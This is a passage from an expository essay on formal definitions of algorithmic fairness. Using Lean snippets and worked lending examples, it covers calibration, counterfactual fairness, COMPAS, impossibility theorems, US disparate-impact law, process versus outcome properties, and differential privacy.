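A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires this only for the people who would repay. Neither equalised odds nor equal opportunity implies demographic parity. If two out of four men and two out of three women would repay, a program that makes no mistakes satisfies equalised odds, but it approves 50% of the men and 67% of the women.

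Calibration applies to a predicted probability of repayment, `q`, and not to the decision:

```lean
def calibrated (q : Applicant → ℚ) (pop : List Applicant)
    (repays : Applicant → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ a ∈ pop,
    let alike := pop.filter (fun b => q b = q a ∧ b.sex = a.sex)
    (alike.filter repays).length / alike.length = q a
```

Among women with a predicted chance of 90%, for example, 90% must actually repay, and the same must hold for men. De Raaij's version is stricter and requires the prediction to be the true probability for each individual. No records could confirm that, because each person either repays or does not. The version for groups is easier to check but also easier to satisfy. If 90% of men and 90% of women repay, a program that predicts 90% for everybody is calibrated, although it says nothing about who is a good risk. (Calibration and equalised odds also conflict with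 each other except in special circumstances.)

Both predicates take the function `repays` as an input, but the bank does not know its values for the people it refused. It could lend to a random sample of those it would normally refuse, at some expense, or estimate their behaviour from that of similar borrowers. Such an estimate depends on who counts as similar, which is also the disputed input of individual fairness. Writing `repays` as a function of the applicant also assumes that repayment depends on the person alone. The terms of the loan matter too, since somebody who can afford a loan at 5% interest may default at 15%.

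### Counterfactual fairness

Blindness changes the sex entry and leaves everything else in the record alone. But if an applicant had been born a man, her income and employment history might have been different too. Counterfactual fairness tries to take this into account, with the help of a causal model:

```lean
def counterfactuallyFair (world : Sex → Background → Applicant)
    (f : Applicant → Decision) : Prop :=
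  ∀ (b : Background) (s t : Sex), f (world s b) = f (world t b)
```

The function `world` is the causal model. It takes a person's sex and background, meaning everything about them that sex does not influence, and returns the record they would have as an applicant. The predicate requires that changing the sex, along with everything in the record that depends on it, never changes the decision. As Teuber and Beckert point out, this is blindness applied to the causal model and the program combined. The same tools can therefore check both criteria.

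The result then depends heavily on the causal model. In one of Teuber and Beckert's examples, a credit score is the sum of an income figure and a ranking of the applicant's postcode. People over 60 live in better areas, and their rankings run from −1 to 5, while younger people's run from −3 to 3. One program ignores age and uses the same cut-off for everybody. Another approves people over 60 with scores of at least 8 and everyone else with scores of at least 6. In the model, being in the other age group would change the first program's decision for 27% of people and the second program's for 23%, so the program that ignores age is less fair on this measure.

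The second program approves 40% of both age groups, because the extra two points it requires exactly cancel the advantage in postcodes. It still fails for 23% of people because the model draws two separate postcode rankings for each person, one for each age group. For example, a person might have a ranking of 3 if young and −1 if old.

Suppose instead that everybody's ranking if old is their ranking if young plus two. This second causal model predicts the same data on incomes and postcodes in each age group as the first, but under it the second program satisfies counterfactual fairness, because the extra two points cancel for each individual. No survey of applicants could determine which model is right, because nobody can observe the same person in both age groups at the same time. Anyone who proves that a lender is counterfactually fair must therefore assume at least this part of the model.

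Counterfactual fairness can require a program to use the protected attribute. In another example, which Teuber and Beckert adapt from earlier work, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only a driver's gender and the power of the car. In the causal model, power depends partly on aggressiveness and partly on gender. Pricing on power alone would overcharge the gender that prefers powerful cars, so the insurer needs to use gender as well, to subtract its effect on power and recover the aggressiveness. A program that does this is counterfactually fair, but R3 would forbid it because it is not blind.

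### Equality, equity and who decides what people need

All the criteria so far concern a program. Another approach is to look at one finished allocation and ask whether it is fair. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, offer a general vocabulary for such questions, made up of agents, resources, their attributes, and an outcome that records who receives what. A fairness measure assigns each outcome a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair). Three of their measures give only these two extreme values:

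- Equality holds if everybody receives the same total value.
- Equity holds if everybody receives at least what they need.
- Strict equity holds if everybody receives exactly what they need.

In their main example, six people apply for a subsidy. Alice and David need 10, Bob and Eve need 20, and Carol and Frank need 30. The available payments are 10, 20 and 30. Here is how the three measures judge several allocations:

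| Alice, Bob, Carol, David, Eve, Frank | Total | Equality | Equity | Strict equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 180 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 120 | Yes | No | No |
| 10, 20, 30, 10, 20, 30 | 120 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30, 20, 10, 30, 20, 10 | 120 | No | No | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No |

Three of the allocations cost the same but satisfy different sets of fairness criteria. The allocation in the last row is perfectly equal because it gives nobody anything, which makes it the counterpart of the classifier that always answers yes.

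Equity and strict equity take an additional input, a function that gives each person's need. Mendez and Kampik prove that equality is a case of strict equity in which everyone's need equals the amount that one arbitrary person received. If each person's need instead equals the amount that person received, every allocation is strictly equitable, including the one in the fourth row of the table.

Something similar happens in their real-life example, Australia's child care subsidy. They define a family's need as A$400 a week multiplied by a percentage from the government's own payment schedule, which falls from 90% to 0% as the family's income rises. A government that follows its schedule therefore satisfies strict equity automatically, even if the schedule leaves some families unable to pay for child care.

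Mendez and Kampik also provide software called Tiles, in which users build a fairness measure by connecting blocks. For equality, one block lists the agents, the next computes what each received, and a third checks that the amounts are equal. Tiles is written in Soda, the language of their marketplace example, and Soda allows proofs in Lean. However, the paper on the metamodel gives all its proofs in prose rather than Lean, including the proofs that strict equity implies equity and that the blocks for equality and equity match their definitions. Both results are simple and look correct.

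The paper measures bias in predictions by how strongly being wrongly labelled high-risk correlates with belonging to a protected group. A strong correlation gives a value near 1, which in this framework means fair, so the measure is inverted. It is also undefined for a system that never wrongly labels anybody high-risk, because the formula then divides by zero.

One of the propositions is also false. It states that group fairness, meaning similar approval rates in two groups, prevents envy between people who differ only in the protected attribute. An earlier example in the same paper is a counterexample. Six people apply for a loan, and the bank approves two out of three in each group, so group fairness holds. Alice gets a loan and David does not, although the only recorded difference between them is the protected attribute, so David has reason to envy Alice. The prose proof assumes that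 group fairness guarantees David the same as Alice, but equal group averages don't guarantee anything to an individual. Anyone trying to prove the proposition in Lean would have got stuck at that step.

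## Whether a list of fairness criteria can show that a system is fair

Researchers have not agreed on one fairness criterion, and a bank may not be able to show that its program is fair by proving that it satisfies several. Some theorems show that certain criteria cannot hold together, and one from 2026 is supposed to show that no finite list is ever enough.

### The COMPAS dispute

Courts across the United States use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its predictions with what defendants later did. de Raaij reproduces the main figures:

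| | White | African American |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among people who did not reoffend | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Labelled lower risk, among people who did reoffend | 47.7% | 28.0% |

The mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that among defendants with the same score, the same share reoffended in both groups.

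Both findings can be true because ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things. ProPublica took the people who had not reoffended and counted how many COMPAS had labelled high-risk. Northpointe took the people with a given score and counted how many had reoffended. In the COMPAS data that *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) uses, 53% of one group and 39% of the other reoffended. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect program usually cannot treat the groups equally on both measures.

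### The conflict in whole numbers

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and half the men and a fifth of the women would default. These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The program flags applicants it expects to default, and the bank refuses them. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of its flags are correct.

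| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Share of good payers refused | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The bank refuses one in five of the men who would have repaid, but only one in twenty of the women who would have. In both groups, it makes one wrong refusal for every four correct ones. The rates differ because the bank correctly refuses more men than women, so it also wrongly refuses more men, and because fewer men than women would have repaid.

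Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who would default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the program misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers it flags. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the men and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the women. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is correct, in which case both are zero.

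The bank could bring the men's rate down to 5% by flagging fewer men. If 80% of flags still have to be correct, it can wrongly flag 25 men and correctly flag 100. It would then lend to 400 men who default, instead of 100. Defaulting damages a borrower's credit record, so many of those extra 300 men could end up worse off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that enforcing several popular criteria can similarly harm the groups they were designed to protect.

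### The version for scores

COMPAS gives scores as well as labels, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores. Suppose the program gives each applicant a probability of default, and that:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- the people who would default have the same average score, y, in both groups;
- the people who would repay have the same average score, x, in both groups.

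Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that these conditions almost never hold together. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. That average is also a mixture of x and y, so

p(men) = p(men) · y + (1 − p(men)) · x,

and the same equation holds for women. Subtracting one from the other gives

p(men) − p(women) = (p(men) − p(women)) · (y − x).

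If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everybody who would default has a score of 1 and everybody who would repay has a score of 0. The conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or the program predicts perfectly.

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration even more directly. If men and women are equally likely to score above any given cut-off, their average scores are equal. But calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, and the base rates differ.

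Even a bank that knew everyone's true chance of repaying would run into this problem. In an example from de Raaij, a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 75%. The chances range evenly from 0% to 100% in one group and from 50% to 100% in the other. The bank refuses about 56% of the people in the first group who would have repaid, but about 42% of those in the second.

### The Pokémon theorem

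All these results concern particular combinations of criteria, but Smola and Smola consider any finite list whose criteria all hold. They prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, some further criterion fails.

A small example shows why. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into four income bands:

| Band | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
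| Women | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Difference, δ | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 |

A criterion gives each band a weight and requires the average weight to be the same for men and women. The two averages are equal exactly when the weights, each multiplied by the difference δ in its band, add up to zero. Two lists of numbers with this property are called orthogonal, or at right angles.

If the program approves bands 3 and 4, demographic parity has weights (0, 0, 1, 1) and holds, because the sum is −10 + 10 = 0. Equal average band has weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and also holds, because the sum is 10 − 20 − 30 + 40 = 0. Using the differences δ = (10, −10, −10, 10) as the weights gives a criterion that fails, because the sum is 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 400. This method finds a failing criterion whenever the groups differ in any band, since a sum of squares is zero only if every difference is zero. Here, the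 criterion fails because 70% of men but only 50% of women are in the highest or lowest band.

Real applicants have incomes that vary continuously, so their data can differ in infinitely many ways. Smola and Smola handle this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two applicants are. It lets them represent each group's data as a point, μ, in an infinite-dimensional space. They choose a kernel for which different distributions always give different points. Each criterion is then a direction v, and the proof is the same as before:

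1. Let δ = μ(men) − μ(women). Since the groups' data differ, δ is not zero.
2. All m criteria on the list hold, so ⟨vᵢ, δ⟩ = 0 for each of them, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the generalised version of "multiply and add".
3. Take a new criterion in the direction of δ, scaled to length 1: v = δ/‖δ‖. It is orthogonal to every criterion on the list.
4. It fails, because ⟨v, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖ > 0.

This does not depend on base rates, so it applies even where the theorems about COMPAS allow an exception.

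### How much remains after many criteria

Longer lists do help if somebody chooses the criteria well. The best ones are the directions in which the applicants' data vary most. Write λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the amounts of variation, from largest to smallest. Smola and Smola prove that after the best m criteria, the largest difference that can remain is

R · λₘ₊₁ʳ,

where R limits the size of the difference between the groups, and r describes how far that difference is concentrated in the directions of greatest variation. For example, if λ falls in proportion to 1/m² and r is ½, the remainder falls in proportion to 1/m. Ten times as many criteria would leave about a tenth as much, but the worst case never reaches zero.

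Smola and Smola also measured the remainder on three real datasets. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after only two criteria, but these were mathematical combinations of the recorded features rather than familiar criteria such as equal error rates.

They derive an approximate version of the theorem for scores as well. If a calibrated score satisfies the best m criteria for equal error rates, its average distance from the true outcome is at most

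1 / (√(m + 1) × the gap in base rates).

For the bank's gap of 0.3, this bound is above 1 until the list has 11 criteria, so it gives no information about shorter lists, such as one with five criteria. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes about 1,100 criteria.

### From the theorem to the moral

Smola and Smola conclude that satisfying a finite list of criteria never certifies that an algorithm is fair. Their conclusion depends on counting any difference between the groups that a criterion can detect as unfairness, and they call ‖δ‖ "residual unfairness". In the example, however, the failed criterion concerned the spread of incomes among applicants and did not involve the bank's program. People who think fairness concerns how a lender treats applicants would not call a difference in that spread unfair. Others might, if they think it came about through past injustice, and this disagreement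 cannot be resolved mathematically.

If fairness concerns only the program's decisions, a short list can be complete. If a program has two possible answers and approves men and women at equal rates, its decisions have the same distribution for both groups, so no further comparison of those distributions can reveal a difference. For equalised odds, two comparisons are enough. Blindness (R3) is a statement about individuals, and a proof of it covers every applicant. Smola and Smola acknowledge that individual and causal criteria lie outside their framework.

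The theorem matters more when someone certifies data instead of a program. Suppose a supplier sells the bank applicant records and shows that they pass several fairness tests. A new program that uses the same records might approve bands 1 and 4, perhaps because of an odd pattern in past loans, and so approve 70% of men and 50% of women. No finite list of tests on the records can rule out every such program unless someone restricts the class of possible programs in advance.

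Some researchers try to solve this by transforming the records so that any program using them will be fair. Smola and Smola prove that this cannot fully work when base rates differ. If the transformed records have the same distribution for men and women, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the records contain no information about who will repay.

### Holding several criteria approximately

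A bank would rarely need exact equality. With base rates of 30% and 25% and the same 80% figures as before, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of 8.6% and 6.7%, a gap of about two percentage points that many regulators would accept.

Even base rates of 50% and 20% leave some room if the bank spreads the differences over several measures:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are correct | 85% | 75% |
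| Defaulters missed | 25% | 15% |
| Good payers flagged | 13% | 7% |

All three gaps are at most ten percentage points. The formula allows these figures, though the bank would still have to find a program that achieves them.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) worked out which combinations of error rates are possible for given base rates and tolerances, then searched for suitable models on five real datasets. They report that allowing a small margin of error often lets many models satisfy all three criteria, even when base rates differ moderately. Satisfying the criteria was often easier when only a limited number of people could be selected, for example when a bank had a fixed number of loans to give out.

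Gultchin and colleagues prove that, as the tolerances shrink towards zero, a program that satisfies both kinds of criteria must be nearly perfect, or wrong about nearly everybody, unless the base rates are nearly equal. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Bell and colleagues discuss gaps of 2%, 5% or even 10%, while this theorem applies to sufficiently small gaps and does not give a usable figure for how small.

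Better predictions reduce the conflict between the criteria. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) expresses this as an equation, in which weighted violations of calibration and of equal average scores must add up to a total that is zero only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. The bank can shift violations from one criterion to another, but the equation does not determine whether it should.

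Smola and Smola give a similar trade-off between demographic parity and equalised odds. Suppose the bank wants to flag 80% of defaulters and 20% of good payers, a difference of 60 points. With a base-rate gap of 0.3, the gap in approval rates and the largest gap in error rates must add up to at least 0.3 × 60 = 18 points. A program that achieves those figures for both sexes refuses 50% of men and 32% of women, a gap of exactly 18 points.

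Somebody still has to choose the tolerances and decide which errors matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that these choices depend on how the system is used. If a test only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most. If a court uses the test to detain people, false positives matter more, because each one means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs calibrated scores.

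### What a proof assistant adds

Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of either theorem about COMPAS, but comparable results have been formalised. *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Liang) proves in Lean that no voting system with three or more alternatives can meet three basic conditions. Reservoir's *Apportionmentlib* lists a finished Lean proof of the Balinski–Young theorem, an impossibility result about sharing out seats. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of which features matter most to a model, and includes a file on fairness audits. Its Lean development has 305 theorems and lemmas and no `sorry` placeholders, but it adds 16 axioms. The central theorem uses none of the axioms about how models behave, but a reader would have to check separately whether the fairness results use them.

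Chouldechova's result takes only a few lines once the formula is in place. Here `p` and `q` are the two base rates, and the premises `men` and `women` are her formula with the divisions multiplied out:

```lean
theorem equal_base_rates (p q ppv fpr fnr : ℚ)
    (ppv_pos : 0 < ppv) (ppv_le : ppv ≤ 1)
    (fpr_pos : 0 < fpr) (fnr_le : fnr ≤ 1)
    (men   : fpr * (1 - p) * ppv = p * (1 - ppv) * (1 - fnr))
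    (women : fpr * (1 - q) * ppv = q * (1 - ppv) * (1 - fnr)) :
    p = q := by
  have pos : 0 < fpr * ppv + (1 - ppv) * (1 - fnr) :=
    add_pos_of_pos_of_nonneg (mul_pos fpr_pos ppv_pos)
      (mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.mpr ppv_le) (sub_nonneg.mpr fnr_le))
  exact mul_right_cancel₀ pos.ne' (by linear_combination women - men)
```

A proof that two groups with the same PPV, FPR and FNR have equal base rates needs the premise `fpr_pos`, that the program wrongly flags at least somebody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says all three rates can match only in the two usual exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier, which is slightly false. Suppose the program flags 400 of the 500 men who would default, 160 of the 200 women who would default, and nobody who would repay. In both groups every flag is correct, the program misses 20% of defaulters, and the false positive rate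 is zero. All three rates match, although the base rates differ and the program is not perfect.

The premise `ppv_pos` is also needed. It excludes a program that is wrong about everybody, an exception that Gultchin and colleagues include in their theorem. It also excludes a program that approves everybody, because it flags nobody and Lean computes its PPV as zero.

Garg (2026) reports many small discoveries of this kind in *EconCSLib*. EconCSLib is a Lean library in which AI agents formalise research papers from economics and computer science. By July 2026 it contained 20 complete papers and 4 partial ones, in almost a million lines of code. Its papers on fairness cover online ratings, recommendations and the division of goods, but they do not include the Kleinberg–Mullainathan–Raghavan or Chouldechova theorems.

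One of the papers, on rating systems that start each seller with an assumed record so that a few early reviews do not have too much influence, stated that giving more weight to the assumed record strictly reduces the variance of a seller's rating. But if a seller's chance of a good review is exactly 0 or 1, every review is the same and the variance is already zero, so it cannot fall. The Lean version adds the condition that the chance is strictly between 0 and 1. In a paper on recommendations, a bound seems to be missing a factor of 2. A proof about dividing goods fairly appears to use the smallest suitable endpoint of an interval where it needs the largest. Garg found no fatal mistakes, and the main conclusions still hold after the corrections.

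Lean's acceptance of these proofs is good evidence that the formal statements follow from their assumptions and definitions. There is less evidence that the statements match the papers. A language model compared the two, and Garg worries that it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements. People had reviewed only 10 of the 27 statements in the ratings paper and none in the other papers, and they were uncertain about two of the 10. Garg, who wrote no Lean code for the project, is unsure whether one of the definitions means what it should.

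### Disparate impact in American law

Regulators and courts have to choose between requirements like R3 and R4. These roughly correspond to two concepts in American law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intention.

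The legal test for disparate impact involves more than equal rates. *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that a lender may defend a practice that has a disparate impact if the practice is necessary for a legitimate business interest and no less discriminatory alternative exists. To write this test as a predicate, somebody would have to supply the possible alternatives and a measure of business need.

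On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that the order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the order also called for the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the disparate-impact standard.

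Several agencies have since changed their rules:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds, as McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) reports. Ogletree Deakins lists matching rules from four other departments in 2026.
- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) gives a 90-day delay before it takes effect.
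- In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the employment guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, the Justice Department's lawyers argue that these guidelines push employers to make decisions because of their racial outcomes. The mathematics partly supports this argument. A bank with calibrated scores and unequal base rates can often equalise its approval rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then the program is no longer blind. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the employment commission, objects that AI hiring tools can have biases built in. A test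 based on intention could easily miss the effect of a blind program that happens to rely on a proxy such as postcode.

The legal question remains open. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) says that the June opinion binds only the commission, and that workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute. For lenders, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts lawsuits against the new rule and notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules of their own. A bank that lends in those states may still have to justify unequal approval rates there, even though the federal bureau no longer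 looks for them.

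## Process properties and outcome properties

A process property describes how a system reaches and carries out its decisions, while an outcome property describes what happens to people or the world as a result. R2, that no refusal takes effect before a review, is a process property, and a bank can prove it without knowing what becomes of the people it refuses. R5, that the system does applicants no harm, is an outcome property. The bank cannot state it without some account of how loans and refusals affect applicants.

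To make the distinction exact, write a requirement as a predicate on a system model and a world model, and ask whether the world model ever makes a difference:

```lean
def isProcess (P : SystemModel → WorldModel → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ s w w', P s w ↔ P s w'
```

A predicate that passes this test is a process property; any other is an outcome property. Suppose that in one world model a refused applicant finds a cheaper loan elsewhere, and in another she loses her home. R2 holds in both or in neither, because it concerns only the order of reviews and letters, whereas R5 may hold in one and fail in the other.

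People often conclude that process properties can be formalised while outcome properties are contested. That runs together two questions: whether a property depends on a world model, and whether people agree that a given predicate captures the requirement. The answers come in all four combinations:

| | Mostly agreed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Process property | No refusal takes effect before a review | Ignoring sex, as a standard of fair treatment |
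| Outcome property | Death within 30 days of an operation | Harm, respect |

### Agreed and disputed definitions

People could argue about what counts as a review, but once the bank has settled that, few would deny that `reviewedFirst` expresses R2.

Hospitals often report how many patients die within 30 days of an operation. No description of a hospital's software determines that number, yet anyone with two dates can apply the definition:

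```lean
def diedWithin30 (operation : Nat) (death : Option Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ d, death = some d ∧ d ≤ operation + 30
```

Days are numbers here, and `death` is `none` for a patient who is still alive. A death on day 31 does not count, which is arbitrary but clear. Proving anything about such deaths in advance is hard. A theorem that a hospital's scheduling program keeps them below 2% would have a clear meaning, but proving it would require a world model of disease and surgery, and nobody has a good one.

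Blindness to sex also has an exact definition, and it is a process property. A program that satisfies `blind` ignores the sex entry, so the predicate is an uncontroversial formalisation of R3. People dispute whether it also formalises "the bank treats men and women fairly", because they disagree about whether ignoring sex is enough to make a lender fair.

Naudts and Vedder argue in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* that ignoring sex and ethnicity only looks neutral. An employer who ignores them usually selects on merit instead, which requires someone to decide what makes a good employee. People who had fewer chances to develop the chosen skills will then do worse. A bank that rewards unbroken employment, for instance, will give lower scores to applicants who took years off to raise children, most of whom are women. Naudts and Vedder would allow decision-makers to consider sex in order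 to redress such a disadvantage. The US Justice Department's lawyers, who object when employers make decisions with racial outcomes in mind, presumably would not allow this.

A richer logic still requires someone to supply the moral judgement. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) adds operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that" to temporal logic. In this logic, a statement is obligatory if it is true in every possible world that a given relation marks as acceptable. Whoever writes the specification must supply that relation, and so decide what is acceptable. Priya and Rao used an automated prover to check COMPAS and a loan prediction system against requirements such as not using sensitive features, and found that each system violated some of them. They acknowledge that formalisation may leave out parts of moral deliberation.

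Harm depends on the world, and people disagree about what it is. Respect is harder to classify, because people also disagree about which row of the table it belongs in. If an applicant finds her refusal letter humiliating, that is an outcome. But many people think a lender can also fail to respect an applicant who never finds out, for example by scoring her on a stereotype. That would make respect at least partly a process property.

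### Equal approval rates and the word "outcome"

R4, equal approval rates for men and women, is a process property by this test, although researchers often class such criteria as outcome fairness. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), for example, uses "outcome fairness" for the fairness of the decisions themselves. With the program and this year's list of applicants fixed, the approval rates are the same whether every borrower repays or interest rates double and most borrowers default. R4 therefore needs a population model but not a world model.

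Process and outcome properties can interact. If women who were refused loans tell their friends not to apply, this year's decisions affect who applies next year, so a claim that approval rates will stay equal for ten years depends on a world model. Equalised odds is a borderline case because it depends on who would repay, which is a fact about the world, but not on how a loan or a refusal affects anyone.

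*Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) also uses "outcome" for the decision itself. It represents a decision as an input, a rule, and the result the rule gives for that input. Some standards apply to the rule and others to the result, and a bad rule sometimes gives a good result. Blindness is a property of the rule, so a single refusal cannot show whether a program is blind.

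### When a fair process settles the matter

John Rawls argued that whether a process property makes the result fair depends on whether there is a separate standard for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* summarises his three cases.

In perfect procedural justice, a standard separate from the procedure defines the fair outcome, and the procedure guarantees that outcome. For example, two people can divide a cake equally if one cuts and the other picks first. In a proof assistant, this would be a theorem that the process property implies the outcome property. The theorem would need assumptions about the world, such as that the cutter wants a large slice and can cut evenly.

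In imperfect procedural justice, the standard for a correct outcome is separate from the procedure, and no procedure can guarantee that the outcome meets it. A trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but even a properly conducted trial sometimes fails to do so. R2 is like this. If the program wrongly refuses 100 people and reviewers catch 70 of the mistakes, the other 30 refusals satisfy R2 but are still wrong.

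In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for judging the result, so any result of a fair procedure is fair. Suppose a bank has money for two subsidised loans, and two men and two women qualify equally. A fair lottery gives both loans to the men one time in six. When that happens, the approval rate is 100% for the men and 0% for the women, but the women have no obvious grounds for complaint.

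Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, attaches two conditions, using the example of people who make a series of fair bets. The first is that they must actually have made the bets. It is not enough that fair bets could have produced the same distribution of money. As a predicate, that weaker condition would be:

```lean
def reachable (d : Holdings) : Prop :=
  ∃ h, fairBets h ∧ finalHoldings h = d
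```

Rawls points out that a series of fair bets could lead to any division of the players' original money. So `reachable` is true of every such division, including one in which a thief has everything. The specification has to apply `fairBets` to the actual history, so someone has to record it.

The second condition is that the background is fair. A lottery among the four applicants does not help anyone whom the bank wrongly kept off the list. In most lending, people also care whether the bank refuses applicants who would have repaid, which is a standard separate from the procedure. A proof about the bank's procedure is therefore usually only evidence of fair lending, as a well-run trial is evidence of a correct verdict.

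Philosophers disagree about how much procedures matter in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick thought a distribution is just if it arose through a series of legitimate steps, whatever its final shape, while most philosophers judge procedures largely by the results they tend to produce. Even on the majority view, a procedure can have some value of its own, for example because it gives people a proper chance to make their case.

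A fair procedure can also conflict with a fair result. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines procedural fairness as an equal share of decision-making power, in problems where a group repeatedly chooses among options that reward each member differently. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing, and another gives Ann nothing and Ben 2. If each of them decides half the time, Ann averages 5 and Ben averages 1. They would have to choose Ann's option one time in six to equalise their average rewards, at about 1.67 each, and every time to maximise the total. The paper's impossibility results show that this conflict is general, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

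### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers replaced an impossible outcome property with a process property that works well. Suppose the bank lets analysts study its customers' records. A natural requirement is that the analysts learn nothing new about any customer. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain why no useful study can meet it. For example, an analyst who believes that everybody has two left feet would learn from almost any data on feet that she is wrong, and would therefore learn something about every person in the database.

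Differential privacy instead compares what the study would publish with a person's record and without it. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal, so the results cannot depend on the data. If ε is 0.1, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 11%. Like blindness, this is a condition on pairs of runs, but it compares probabilities rather than single results.

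The randomness is essential. If a deterministic procedure gives different results on two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a record at a time must change the result at some step. The datasets before and after that step differ in one record, so anyone who knows the other records and has narrowed that one down to the two possibilities can tell from the result which is correct.

Social scientists used such a procedure, randomised response, long before the definition existed. Suppose the bank asks 1,000 customers whether they have ever hidden a debt on a loan application. Each customer tosses a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who hid a debt says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. So every answer matches the truth with probability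 3/4. If 200 of the customers hid a debt, the expected answers are:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 who hid a debt | 150 | 50 |
| 800 who did not | 200 | 600 |

The bank sees 350 "yes" answers, or 35%. It doubles this and subtracts 50 percentage points, which gives the correct 20%. But it learns fairly little about any one customer, because only 150 of the 350 people who said "yes" had hidden a debt.

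Changing the truth about a customer changes the probability of either answer by a factor of at most 3/4 ÷ 1/4 = 3. Since 3 = e^(ln 3), randomised response is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The check is short in Lean:

```lean
def response (truth answer : Bool) : ℚ :=
  if answer = truth then 3/4 else 1/4

theorem ratio_at_most_three (t t' a : Bool) :
    response t a ≤ 3 * response t' a := by
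  cases t <;> cases t' <;> cases a <;> norm_num [response]
```

Here `response` gives the probability of an answer, and the proof works through all eight combinations.

### SampCert

De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, present SampCert, a Lean library with over 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon Web Services uses its verified algorithms in its own differential privacy products. With the sums of probabilities shortened to `prob`, the library's central definition is:

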